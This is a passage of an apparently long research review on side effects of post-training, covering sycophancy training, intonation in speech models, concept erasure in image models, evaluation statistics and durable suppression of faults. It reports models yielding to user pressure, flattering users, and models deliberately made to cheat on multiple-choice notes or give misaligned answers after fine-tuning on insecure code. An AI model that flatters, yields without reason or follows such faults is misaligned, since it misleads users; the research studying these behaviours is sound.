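Suppose the model answers 100 of the fact-checking questions and meets pressure after every right answer and evidence after every wrong one. Given its original rates and these changes, it would end with about 35 right answers before training, 35 after anti-pressure training and 51 after joint training. With anti-pressure training, the gain in firmness would cancel out the loss in updating. Both kinds of training used the same model and loss function, so most of the damage here came from pairs that rewarded firmness and never included a good reason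 to give way.

Joint training improved both behaviours in nine of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen3-8B, which had rarely yielded before joint training, accounted for three of the seven failures. For Llama on algebra problems, joint training increased yielding.

The evidence in these tests always supported the right answer, so a model that accepted any reference note would score perfectly on updating. Ma and colleagues partly checked for this by presenting the same notes as the user's own opinion, which lowered the original models' updating rates by 7 to 15 points. They did not test false or conflicting evidence.

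They also looked for a shared cause inside the models. On the questions about misconceptions, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to yielding were also among the top 50 for updating. The directions in activation space for the two behaviours had a cosine of around 0.6. Both measurements compare conversations with and without a follow-up message, so some of the similarity may come from the follow-up's presence alone. A cosine of 0.6 also leaves plenty of room to separate the two directions, since projecting either one out of the other would keep 80% of the other's length.

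Ma and colleagues propose applying such a projection to steering directions instead of gradients. They remove from each direction the part that lies along the other and steer the model with what is left. They count a setting as selective if yielding does not rise and updating improves with both presentations of the evidence. Separating the directions increased the number of selective settings from five to ten out of 36. The best setting for Llama-3.1-8B reduced yielding by 9.4 points and raised updating by 4.5, roughly half as much as joint training achieved on the same kind of question. For Gemma-3-4B, the best setting used the original directions. Ma and colleagues call this work preliminary and tried it only on the questions about misconceptions.

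### A prompt that asks for honesty and acknowledgement

Larger models may be better at combining the two. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent ones in conversations where another language model plays a user who keeps pressing for agreement. In one example, the user insists that the Earth is flat and says that friends have just humiliated them for it. A good reply states that the Earth is round and also takes the humiliation seriously.

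An automated judge grades sycophancy and acknowledgement on separate scales. Sycophancy includes giving way without a reason and offering undeserved praise. A model fails on acknowledgement if it ignores what the user has shared, distorts it or overrides the user's choices. Of the 500 scenarios, 390 test for sycophancy and 110 for acknowledgement.

With an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26–64% of the relevant scenarios, but seven of the eight failed to acknowledge the user in at most 5.5%. Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a prompt that puts accuracy first. In every model, it reduced sycophancy but made failures to acknowledge the user more common, and this increase was significant in five.

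A calibrated prompt was also written for four of the models. It keeps the factual prompt's rules about holding a position under pressure, but tells the model to show proportionate warmth and recognise what the user discloses. The table shows the percentage of failures for two of these four models.

| Model | Prompt | Sycophancy | Failure to acknowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4 | 5.5 |
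| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Calibrated | 24.9 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Factual | 7.4 | 41.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary | 27.4 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Calibrated | 8.2 | 0.9 or less |
| GPT-6 Astra | Factual | 3.1 | 15.5 |

On the other two models, the calibrated prompt reduced sycophancy from 55.1% to 28.2% (GLM 5.3) and from 42.3% to 18.7% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). With this prompt, each of the four models failed to acknowledge the user in at most two of the 110 scenarios, compared with 8–42% of scenarios with the factual prompt.

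The calibrated prompt was at least as good as the ordinary one on both scales, so sycophancy could be greatly reduced without making the models cold. Among the prompts tried, reducing it further did worsen acknowledgement. The factual prompt was 5 to 18 points better on sycophancy but much worse on acknowledgement. On a subset of 200 scenarios, an accuracy prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still increased failures of acknowledgement in two of four models.

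Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the calibrated prompt by hand against the same rules the judge applies, so it may work less well elsewhere. The prompt also doesn't change the models' weights, so the results show that these models can already produce replies that are both honest and considerate, but not that training against sycophancy would preserve this ability.

One of the sycophancy rules forbids refusing to update on good evidence, the failure that Ma and colleagues induced by training. No model broke this rule, even with the factual prompt. Large models may be better at updating, or an instruction may do less harm than training. The evidence in these conversations may also have been too obvious to miss.

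### Intonation in synthetic speech

Text-to-speech models have a similar problem. A program can check whether speech is intelligible by transcribing it and counting the mistakes, but it can't easily check whether the intonation sounds natural. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained a Korean model for call centres with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several outputs for the same prompt. The reward was

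$$R=\frac{1}{0.6/U_c+0.4/U_\ell}$$

where $U_c$ falls as the transcription has more wrong characters, and $U_\ell$ rises with a likelihood score. Neither term measures intonation. After training, the model made fewer errors but its pitch varied much less, and listeners disliked the result.

Shin and colleagues also tried DPO. In each round, people compared 200 pairs of recordings, and the model then trained on their choices. The table gives the percentage of wrong characters and an Elo rating based on blind comparisons, in which listeners chose the recording with the more natural pitch and flow.

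| Training | Wrong characters, % | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.90 | 1150 |
| GRPO for intelligibility | 2.20 | 754 |
| GRPO, with a reward for likeness to the speaker | 42.63 | 879 |
| DPO, round 1 | 5.80 | 1097 |
| DPO, round 2 | 3.60 | 1190 |
| DPO, round 3 | 3.30 | 1064 |

On the usual Elo scale, the gap between the original model and the one trained for intelligibility means listeners would prefer the original about 91% of the time. That is a large loss for a 0.7-point drop in errors. The reward for likeness made the results worse, partly because the model often failed to stop speaking.

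Shin and colleagues applied DPO with human preferences to the original model, not to the one whose intonation had been flattened. They therefore showed how to avoid the flattening rather than how to repair it, although they say that human preferences restored the intonation. The original model already sounded good, and only the model from the second round beat it. The gap was 40 points, which corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons and could be due to chance, since the 596 votes were spread over nine systems.

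A reward that includes intonation might have kept the benefit of GRPO without flattening the speech. In *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this for voice cloning, where a model is given a short recording and reads new text in the same voice. Their starting model, Qwen3-TTS, tends to copy a flat delivery along with the voice. They wanted it to keep the voice but suit the delivery to the text.

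Training had three stages. The model first learned from preference pairs by DPO. Reinforcement learning then rewarded expressiveness, sound quality, intelligibility and likeness to the speaker together, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge of expressiveness. The last stage was self-distillation, in which the model received a flat recording and learned to match the predictions it would have made from an expressive one. The emotion score comes from a benchmark, and the automatic likeness score is for English. Listeners gave the ratings in the last two columns.

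| After | Emotion score | Automatic likeness | Likeness, listeners | Expressiveness, listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.5 | 0.72 | 4.00 | 3.40 |
| DPO | 66.8 | 0.55 | 3.80 | 3.70 |
| Reinforcement learning | 69.6 | 0.62 | 3.95 | 3.75 |
| Self-distillation | 81.2 | 0.59 | 3.80 | 3.75 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that a trade-off remains between expressive speech and likeness to the speaker. But some of the loss was avoidable. Reinforcement learning with an explicit reward for likeness improved both English likeness and expressiveness over the DPO stage. After this reinforcement learning, listeners rated likeness only 0.05 below the original, which is within the margin of error, and rated expressiveness as high as they did after the last stage. The last stage helped mostly with speakers the model had not trained on, and the gain was much larger on the benchmark than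 in the listeners' ratings.

The training pairs may have caused some of the initial fall. The preferred recordings came from Gemini's speech model, often after a program had converted them to the target voice, while the rejected ones were the model's own attempts to clone that voice. Training on them could easily move the model away from the target voice, even though Hu and colleagues filtered out poor matches.

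Another of their experiments suggests that a smaller conflict remains. When they dropped the reward for expressiveness, likeness rose from 0.62 to 0.66, but the emotion score for a familiar speaker fell from 92.3 to 62.9. This conflict may partly reflect how they define likeness. An excited person sounds less like a calm recording of the same person, so even a perfect expressive clone might score lower on likeness.

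### Tracing the best attainable combinations

For both sycophancy and speech, a more precise target prevented part of the loss of desirable behaviour, as matched pairs did for motion in video models. Some loss remained, but each study tried only a few methods, so the remaining loss could come from a real trade-off or from the limits of those methods. Telling which would require applying many methods to the same model.

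Suppose developers will accept the artifact in at most a share $a$ of outputs. For each method $m$ and strength $s$, let $A(m,s)$ be the share of outputs that still show the artifact and $W(m,s)$ the score for the wanted behaviour. The best attainable score is

$$F(a)=\max_{m,s}\{\,W(m,s): A(m,s)\le a\,\}$$

With $W_{\text{ref}}$ for the score before the intervention, the loss from any method that meets the limit then splits into two parts:

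$$W_{\text{ref}}-W(m,s)=\underbrace{F(a)-W(m,s)}_{\text{avoidable}}+\underbrace{W_{\text{ref}}-F(a)}_{\text{unexplained}}$$

In the FIGS results, for example, Gemini 3.8 Flash acknowledged the user in 94.5% of scenarios with the ordinary prompt and 58.2% with the factual one, a loss of 36.3 points. If developers accept sycophancy in up to 25% of scenarios, all of this loss is avoidable, because the calibrated prompt also meets that limit and the model acknowledges the user in 99.1% of scenarios with it. If they accept at most 7.4%, only the factual prompt of the three meets the limit, and the entire loss is unexplained.

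Three prompts are too few to tell what happens between those limits. Developers who picked the calibrated or factual prompt at random, with equal probability, would get about 16% sycophancy and 21% failures of acknowledgement. A new prompt would have to do better than such mixtures to improve on what developers can already achieve.

For training, the experiment could start from one model and compare DPO on anti-pressure pairs, DPO on joint pairs, added ties, an anchored loss and gradient projection, each at several strengths. It would need a control like the one Shi and colleagues used, with the same conversations in a neutral tone, to separate the effect of the target from the effect of further training. The pairs should come from about equally sycophantic sources, because otherwise even neutral data can make a model more sycophantic. Researchers should choose the best settings on one set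 of prompts and report the results on another, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

Such an experiment can show that a loss was avoidable but not that it was necessary, since someone may later find a better method. Sampling from the original model is another useful check. If a share $q$ of its outputs are free of the artifact and also show the wanted behaviour, then a policy that produces only those outputs exists, at a KL divergence of $-\ln q$ from the original model (about 3.0 for $q=5\%$). Since the same output can have both properties, any loss that remains comes from the difficulty of training the network to produce such outputs reliably.

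Shared weights are one possible source of that difficulty. Researchers could test this by repeating the comparison on models like those Wybitul and colleagues trained, which learned from the same data but differed in how separate they kept one subject from the rest. If the unexplained loss shrank as the separation increased, the way the network stores the two behaviours would cause at least part of it.

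## Whether the side effects can be measured

To find out whether a loss was avoidable, developers need scores that fall when a desirable behaviour weakens. Some common scores stay the same when this happens, and a few rise.

A sound test separately scores the artifact, each desirable behaviour at risk, and general capability, such as knowledge or reasoning. It also needs controls, because scores can change for reasons unrelated to the intervention. Developers should run the reference model on the same prompts and, for images and video, from the same starting noise. They should also train a copy of the model for equally long on neutral data. If a motion score falls from 84 to 73 after the intervention but from 84 to 81 after neutral training, only 8 of the 11 points lost are due to what the model learned from the intervention. Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how much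 the scores vary by chance. Hahm and colleagues used controls of this kind when they tested models that had received only one of their two stages of training.

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six methods that erase a concept from Stable Diffusion, comparing each edited model with the unedited one. Their prompts combine 79 everyday objects with optional sizes, colours and materials, giving 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car". They generated four images per prompt from each model, with the same starting noise before and after the edit, and used four recognition models to check what the images contained. When prompted for concepts that erasure was meant to preserve, the unedited model drew them about 92% of the time. After erasure, the rate was 53–68%, depending on the method and the recognition model,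 and it was lowest for concepts close to the erased one.

Attributes also spread to the wrong objects. After "couch" is erased, a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant. Unedited diffusion models sometimes make this mistake too, so only the increase after erasure counts as a side effect. Saha and colleagues report increases of 17% to 26%.

### How an average can rise while motion falls

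Ordinary DPO lowered the video model's dynamic degree by 11 points on MotionBench, but the plain average of the six VBench scores that Wu and colleagues published rose from 78.3 to 78.9. The other five scores gained 3.0 points on average, and a gain of 2.2 would have been enough to offset the fall in the average.

The gains came partly from the loss of motion. Three of the scores measure how constant the subject and background remain and how smoothly things move, and all three tend to improve when less happens in a clip. A still image would score very well on them. Wu and colleagues therefore scored the smoothness and strength of motion separately. They decided against evaluating with VideoReward, another model trained on human judgements, because it combines the two in a single rating of motion quality.

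### Scores for images

Saha and colleagues write that earlier studies of erasure typically checked about ten kinds of object and otherwise relied on FID, LPIPS and the CLIP score.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of reference images, usually photographs. An image classifier turns each image into a list of features. With $\mu$ for the mean of the features in a set and $\Sigma$ for their covariance, which records how they vary together, the distance between the generated set $g$ and the reference set $r$ is

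$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_g-\mu_r\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_r-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\right)$$

FID doesn't depend on the prompts, so a model that drew a dog for every cat prompt and a cat for every dog prompt could have a perfect score. It also changes little when something rare disappears. In Kim and colleagues' comparison of nudity-removal methods, RECE left FID almost unchanged, but Saha and colleagues found that RECE cut accuracy on preserved concepts to about 59%. The two studies erased different things, but the contrast shows that an unchanged FID is weak evidence that a model can still draw the concepts it was meant to keep.

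The CLIP score compares an image with its prompt. CLIP uses two networks to turn images and text into vectors in the same space, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the prompt's, often multiplied by 100. The score can be used to check whether a dog is present, but it is much less reliable for checking how many dogs there are or which one is chasing the other. It also measures little of the image's overall quality.

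Two other measures compare each image from the edited model with the original model's image for the same prompt and noise. Structural similarity (SSIM) works on small windows of the two images, $x$ and $y$:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness of a window, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance of the two windows, and the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by very small numbers. Identical images score 1. Moving a figure a few pixels can lower SSIM considerably, even though viewers would not mind the change. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) tolerates such shifts better. It measures the distance between the two images' features inside a trained network, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity, so a lower score means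 the images are more alike.

Both measures show how much has changed without distinguishing wanted changes from unwanted ones, so repairing a deformed arm counts against the edited model just as removing someone's hat does. Developers can reduce this problem by using only prompts for which the original image had no artifact.

### Scores for video and text

VBench calculates dynamic degree from optical flow, an estimate of how far each point in the picture moves between frames. It averages the largest 5% of these movements in a clip, counts the clip as dynamic if the average exceeds a threshold, and reports the share of dynamic clips. A dance at half speed may still pass the threshold, so the score can stay the same while motion weakens. The measure also includes camera movement and the movement of one limb melting into another, so removing that artifact can itself lower the score.

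For text, the simplest measure of lexical diversity is the number of distinct words divided by the total number. Longer texts score lower because common words recur, so comparisons need passages of equal length. Each misspelling counts as a new word, which would raise the scores of the misspelt stories that token banning produced. A measure taken within each text also can't detect repetition across texts, such as a model naming the heroine Elara in every story.

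Many behaviours have no formula, so researchers have a judge, either a person or a language model, decide whether each response shows the behaviour, and they report the share that does. This share ignores degree. A model that flatters as often as before but far more lavishly gets the same score. It also includes the judge's mistakes. If the true rate is $p$, the judge recognises a share $s$ of the real cases and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the observed rate is

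$$p_{\text{obs}}=s\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

With $s=0.9$ and $f=0.02$, a true rate of 1% appears as 2.9%, and about two thirds of the flagged responses are false alarms.

### Reward models and frozen video

Random mistakes by a judge make a result noisier, but a judge that shares the bias under study can reverse the result. Wu and colleagues tested two video reward models for such a bias. They took 10,000 five-second generated clips from the data for ordinary DPO and made a frozen copy of each by repeating one of its frames. Each reward model then scored the clip and the copy. VisionReward scored the frozen copy higher in 68–71% of cases, depending on which frame they repeated, while VideoReward did so in only 18–20%.

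Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two models combine their ratings. VideoReward averages its ratings for separate qualities equally. VisionReward weights its ratings to predict which clip people choose overall, and people tended to choose clips with less object movement. The weights therefore reproduce the bias that made the dancer stand still.

The clips came from a video model, so many presumably had flickering or deforming objects. Freezing a frame removes these faults along with the motion, so VisionReward may have been responding partly to their absence. Testing real footage would separate these explanations. Wu and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, but it is enough to rule out VisionReward's overall score as a test of whether motion survived. They instead used its separate rating for dynamics, which did register the loss.

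Reward models also disagree with people for less systematic reasons. Wu and colleagues tested five models on pairs of five-second clips and found that, excluding ties, they chose the same winner as the human annotators in only 51–62% of pairs. GPT o3, a general model with no special training for the task, scored 53% when it judged whole clips and 71% when it judged each second separately and the majority verdict decided the winner.

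### The variety of faces, styles and tones

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar bias in HPS-v2.1, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on human choices between images. HPS-v2.1 favours smooth, glossy pictures. In one example, the prompt asked for minimalism but the image was oily and over-rendered. HPS-v2.1 scored it highly even though people marked it down.

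They trained the image model FLUX.1 Dev to maximise this reward, and with some methods its images for very different prompts became alike. They call this preference mode collapse. To measure it they wrote 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds of variety, that ask for particular faces, painting styles, arrangements of objects or tones. The supplement to *Taming Preference Mode Collapse* defines the four scores:

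- For faces, a recognition network turns each of $N$ portraits into a vector $v_i$, and the score is the average similarity over all pairs, so lower means more varied:

$$\mathrm{IDS}=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{v_i\cdot v_j}{\|v_i\|\,\|v_j\|}$$

- For styles, a program finds the real painting closest to each generated one and counts how many different paintings turn up. From this it estimates the share of the collection that unlimited samples would reach, then divides by the same estimate for a second set of real paintings.
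- For layouts, a detector draws a box around each object, and the score is one minus the average overlap between images made from the same prompt.
- For tones, the score adds up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across all images.

The table compares the original model with five ways of training it. The last row adds the CLIP score to the reward.

| Training | HPS-v2.1 reward | Likeness of faces | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
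|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX) | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO with CLIP | 0.333 | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |

Flow-GRPO earned the highest reward but lost three quarters of its style coverage. A second preference model, ImageReward, also scored Flow-GRPO above the original, so checking it might not have exposed this loss. A capability test showed some damage: Flow-GRPO's score on GenEval, which checks whether images contain the objects a prompt describes, fell from 0.663 to 0.517.

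Measuring variety also requires more than one score. Training with DanceGRPO on the mixed reward made faces more varied than in the original model, but it reduced style coverage more than training on HPS-v2.1 alone did.

None of the four scores measures whether an image matches its prompt. A model that chose its brightness at random would score well on tones, and distorted faces might count as different people. A study helps address this by having 20 participants compare images from the original model and the four models trained without CLIP, and pick the one that best showed the requested variety. For tones, they chose the original in 26.7% of cases, DanceGRPO in 10.3% and Flow-GRPO in 7.7%, so people could see the loss too.

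As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose D²-Align, which learns a correction to the way HPS-v2.1 represents the prompt, then trains the image model on the corrected reward. The comparison in the table favours D²-Align somewhat, because it and SRPO trained the image model for only 20 steps, while the two methods that collapsed ran for 300. In a fairer experiment, Chen and colleagues added the same correction to DanceGRPO and left its other settings unchanged. Style coverage rose to 0.205 and tonal variety to 0.437, both above the original model. The reward reached only 0.319, so more than four fifths of DanceGRPO's gain disappeared along with the collapse. Because the reward is biased, it can't show how much of that gain was worth having.

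### Concepts held out of training

Developers can be misled if they test a model on its preservation set, the examples they used to protect it, because the results show only whether the protection works on those examples. To check for this with TRuST, their method for erasing concepts, Mansi and colleagues used 40 everyday concepts in the preservation loss and kept another 40 for testing.

The average CLIP score fell from 0.3101 to 0.3053 on the concepts used in training and from 0.3091 to 0.3068 on the held-out ones. The held-out concepts fared no worse, as Mansi and colleagues had hoped. But they give no held-out result without the preservation loss, so the experiment can't show whether the loss protected those concepts or they were never at risk. In a separate trial without the loss, erasing "dog" damaged images of cats but not images of mountains or rocks, so a random set of everyday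 concepts may contain few that are at risk.

An average over 40 concepts can also hide the complete loss of one. When Mansi and colleagues erased a combination of concepts, its CLIP score dropped by about 0.12. If one of the 40 held-out concepts dropped by that much and the rest stayed the same, the average would drop by 0.003, which is more than the 0.0023 they observed. Scoring each concept separately would show whether any had been lost. A metric other than CLIP would also help, since TRuST uses the CLIP score to choose which weights to change.

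In their other test, they measured damage within a single image. After erasing Van Gogh's style, they ran 300 prompts for various objects in that style. The style score fell from 0.883 to 0.183, as intended, but the score for the rest of the prompt also fell, from 0.933 to 0.817. If each prompt produced one image, sampling error alone means the true size of this second drop could be between about 0.06 and 0.17.

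Mansi and colleagues describe this as strong preservation, but they traced the drop to natural subjects such as flowers and trees. They suspect that the model links these to Van Gogh because he painted them often. The loss may be severe for a few subjects. If flowers and trees made up a fifth of the prompts and accounted for the whole drop, the score on those prompts would have fallen by 58 points. Running the same prompts without the painter's name would show whether the model has trouble with flowers in general or only when the prompt names Van Gogh.

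### How many responses a test needs

If a model shows a behaviour at a true rate of $p$, the chance of finding no cases in 100 independent responses is $(1-p)^{100}$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 3%. In general, finding no cases in $n$ responses rules out rates above roughly $3/n$ at 95% confidence. The zeros that Hahm and colleagues reported, each from 100 answers, are therefore consistent with true rates of up to about 3%.

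Comparing two models takes many more responses. If a behaviour rises from 1% to 3%, samples of 100 will typically contain one case before the intervention and three after it, a difference that chance often produces. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two rates and $\bar p$ their average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each model needs about

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

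responses. For 1% and 3% this gives about 770. With the imperfect judge described earlier, the observed rates are 2.9% and 4.6%, and the number rises to about 1,830.

These figures assume independent responses, and repeated samples from one prompt are not independent. A prompt about a user's first poem may invite flattery every time, and a prompt about tax law may never do so. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between responses to the same prompt. It is 0 if the prompt makes no difference and 1 if each prompt always or never brings out the behaviour. Then $m$ responses to each of $k$ prompts are worth about

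$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten responses to each of ten prompts, with $\rho=0.3$, are worth 27. Finding no case among them rules out only rates above about 11%. More sampling hardly helps, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $k/\rho$, which is 33 here. New prompts are what a test of this kind lacks.

Giving both models the same prompts removes some of this variation from the comparison, but doesn't show that the result holds for other prompts. Large image tests have the same limitation. Saha and colleagues generated 20,224 images per model, but all from prompts about 79 objects, so the test provides weaker evidence about new kinds of object than the number of images suggests.

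### Side effects that nobody predicted

All these calculations start from a behaviour that somebody has already named. Feng and colleagues argue that a fixed set of tests can't establish whether a generative model has forgotten something, because its outputs are open-ended and what it was meant to forget can return through paraphrases and associations. Side effects raise the same difficulty, since nobody had reason to test for goblins before OpenAI's models began to mention them.

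Supporters of lists can reply that lists are improving. Saha and colleagues generated their list from a hierarchy of objects and attributes, and it exposed losses that older measures had missed. *Erasing More Than Intended* (2025) introduces another benchmark for damage to concepts that nobody meant to erase. Because over-removal is most likely to affect concepts close to the target, Feng and colleagues propose measuring preservation on both ordinary prompts and closely related ones, and combining the two scores in a weighted sum. A list built this way would include cats when the target is dogs, but it would probably not include how a model rates the minds of animals when the training is about the model's own consciousness.

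A broad audit starts from the outputs instead. One version measures the total change and asks how large any single side effect could be. For every behaviour $B$, named or not, a result known as Pinsker's inequality guarantees that

$$|p_{\text{new}}(B)-p_{\text{ref}}(B)|\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

If the KL divergence averages 0.02 on a set of prompts, the frequency of any behaviour on those prompts can have changed by at most 10 percentage points. But the divergence adds up over the tokens of a response. An average of 0.01 per token comes to 2 over 200 tokens, and the limit is then 100 points, which rules out no change at all. The guarantee is useful for short outputs and very small edits.

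Developers can also search for differences by training a classifier to tell the old model's outputs from the new one's, as Tian and Goel did with human and simulated driving. They should leave out outputs that contain the artifact, or the classifier will mostly detect the intended change. If it is right 60% of the time on new outputs, with equal numbers from each model, then some feature of the outputs has changed in frequency by at least 20 points. People can read the outputs it classifies most confidently and try to name that feature. A classifier that does no better than chance is weaker evidence that nothing changed, since a better one might find a difference. Any audit can also miss changes that its prompts don't elicit. The model that Dubiński and colleagues trained partly on insecure code seemed almost harmless until a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

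Audits also produce false alarms. Among 200 behaviours that haven't changed, about ten will show a significant difference at the 5% level. Dividing the significance level by 200 removes most of these, but detecting a rise from 1% to 3% then takes about 2,000 responses per model. The alternative is to use the audit only to find candidates, then test the few largest differences on new responses.

Rare side effects still take many responses to confirm with either method. Confirming a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% takes about 7,800 responses per model. A program can easily count the word "goblin" in that many responses, but a judge would have to assess each one for a slight loss of warmth. A judge that wrongly flagged 2% of responses would produce about seven false alarms for every real case, even at the 0.3% rate.

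## Whether the result survives further training

Developers often train a model further after an intervention, to add skills or adapt it to a particular job. Even if the model passed every test after the intervention, this training may bring back the unwanted behaviour or weaken a desirable one that the intervention had left intact.

The intervention may have removed the unwanted behaviour from the weights, or only made it less likely for now. Two models can each show the behaviour in 2% of outputs even if only one has had it removed from the weights, but further training can reveal the difference. If a treated model relearns the behaviour faster than a similar model that never had it, some trace of it probably remained in the weights.

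### Suppressing a deliberate fault

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) worked with models they had deliberately made faulty. The narrower of the two faults was that the model usually chose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question when an accompanying note endorsed it. The broader one came from fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, after which the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 29.5% of the time.

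The researchers judged each method by how much it suppressed the fault at first, how well the suppression lasted, and how much general ability the model kept. To test durability, they trained the treated models either on more of the data that had caused the fault or on 6,000 unrelated maths and coding problems.

The suppression data for the narrow fault were 1,000 questions with misleading notes. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on sound reasoning and the right answer to each question. Reinforcement learning with GRPO rewarded the right option and penalised the option given in the note. Gradient ascent made the faulty model's cheating answers less likely, alongside training on ordinary questions to protect normal behaviour.

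He and colleagues took the questions that a model answered correctly without a note, and measured cheating as the share on which adding the note made it switch to the wrong option. Gradient ascent left this rate at 44.7% on GPT-OSS-20B. It reduced the rate to 0.6% on the smaller Qwen3-4B, but it also made the model's answers incoherent, so the model got only 0.7% of the questions with notes right. GRPO alone also failed on Qwen3-4B. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, GRPO cut cheating to 1.3%, but accuracy on ordinary questions was 40.8%, compared with 47.4% after supervised fine-tuning alone.

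### Recovering from a bad start

Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, so a model that has begun a bad answer may still finish it. Ordinary reinforcement learning rarely corrects this, because a model whose bad behaviour is mostly suppressed seldom begins a bad answer. If it cheats in 2% of its responses, 92% of groups of four contain no cheating to learn from.

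He and colleagues propose Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), which makes the model practise recovering. They save bad responses from the faulty model, cut them off at random points, and have the model in training continue from there. For a prompt $x$, the set of starting points is

$$\mathcal C(x)=\{(x,\varnothing)\}\cup\{(x,\,y^{(j)}_{<k_j})\}_{j=1}^{n}$$

where $\varnothing$ is a normal start, $y^{(j)}$ is a saved bad response and $k_j$ is the point where the program cuts it. The model samples several continuations from each starting point. The reward $r$ covers only the new text, and training weights each continuation by $(r-\bar r)/s$, where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards from that starting point. Continuations that recover better than others from the same bad beginning become more likely.

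The table gives the results for the narrow fault on GPT-OSS-20B, in percent. The last three columns give the cheating rate.

| Method | Accuracy without notes | After suppression | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.2 | 5.9 | 35.5 | 11.1 |
| GRPO | 56.1 | 6.6 | 36.3 | 12.4 |
| PEARL | 58.7 | 2.0 | 21.8 | 4.1 |

PEARL had the lowest cheating rate at every stage because it had pushed the rate lower to begin with, not because its suppression wore off more slowly. Further training on the reasoning problems roughly doubled the odds of cheating for all three methods, while training on the cheating examples multiplied them by eight or nine for supervised fine-tuning and GRPO and by almost 14 for PEARL. On Qwen3-4B, however, the effect of supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL's after 2,000 cheating examples.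 He and colleagues attribute this to training data that targeted the misleading notes directly.

Before it was trained on examples of cheating, GPT-OSS-20B already switched to the wrong option 26.1% of the time. The model treated with PEARL stayed below that rate even after training on those examples.

All the notes in these experiments were wrong, so a model could also do well by rejecting whatever a note recommends. Users would presumably want it to give some weight to a correct expert opinion. Ma and colleagues found that training a model to resist pressure could make it ignore good evidence, and the same could have happened here. The experiments would not have revealed this, because He and colleagues measured general ability only by accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

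### Relearning the broad fault

For the broad fault, He and colleagues used 500 examples of safe, helpful advice as suppression data. The table shows the percentage of GPT-OSS-20B's answers that were misaligned as the model trained on more insecure code. GRPO and PEARL both started after a short round of supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | Before more insecure code | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
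|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never faulty | 1.5 | 13.3 | 26.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Supervised recovery from bad starts | 1.6 | 5.1 | 12.5 |
| Gradient ascent on insecure code | 4.3 | 9.4 | 14.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 3.4 | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| GRPO | 3.2 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| PEARL | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The treated models learned the fault more slowly than the original model did. If suppression had only hidden the fault, one would expect them to learn it faster. But safe advice might protect any model, even one that was never faulty, which could mask a remaining trace of the fault.

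On this fault, PEARL's suppression wore off more slowly, with the odds of a misaligned answer rising by a factor of 1.6, compared with 4.4 for supervised fine-tuning. Exposure to bad beginnings alone can't explain this, because supervised training on the same beginnings with a fixed correction didn't last nearly as well. PEARL also samples more responses than ordinary GRPO, but when He and colleagues gave both methods the same number per prompt, GRPO still ended at 1.5% and PEARL at 0.1%. GPT-4o-mini supplied both the rewards and the scores, but PEARL also did best when other models judged the answers.

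Further training on unrelated reasoning problems did not bring the broad fault back under any of the methods tested. PEARL also preserved general ability fairly well, answering 53.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 55.2% for the original model.

### Side effects of consistency training

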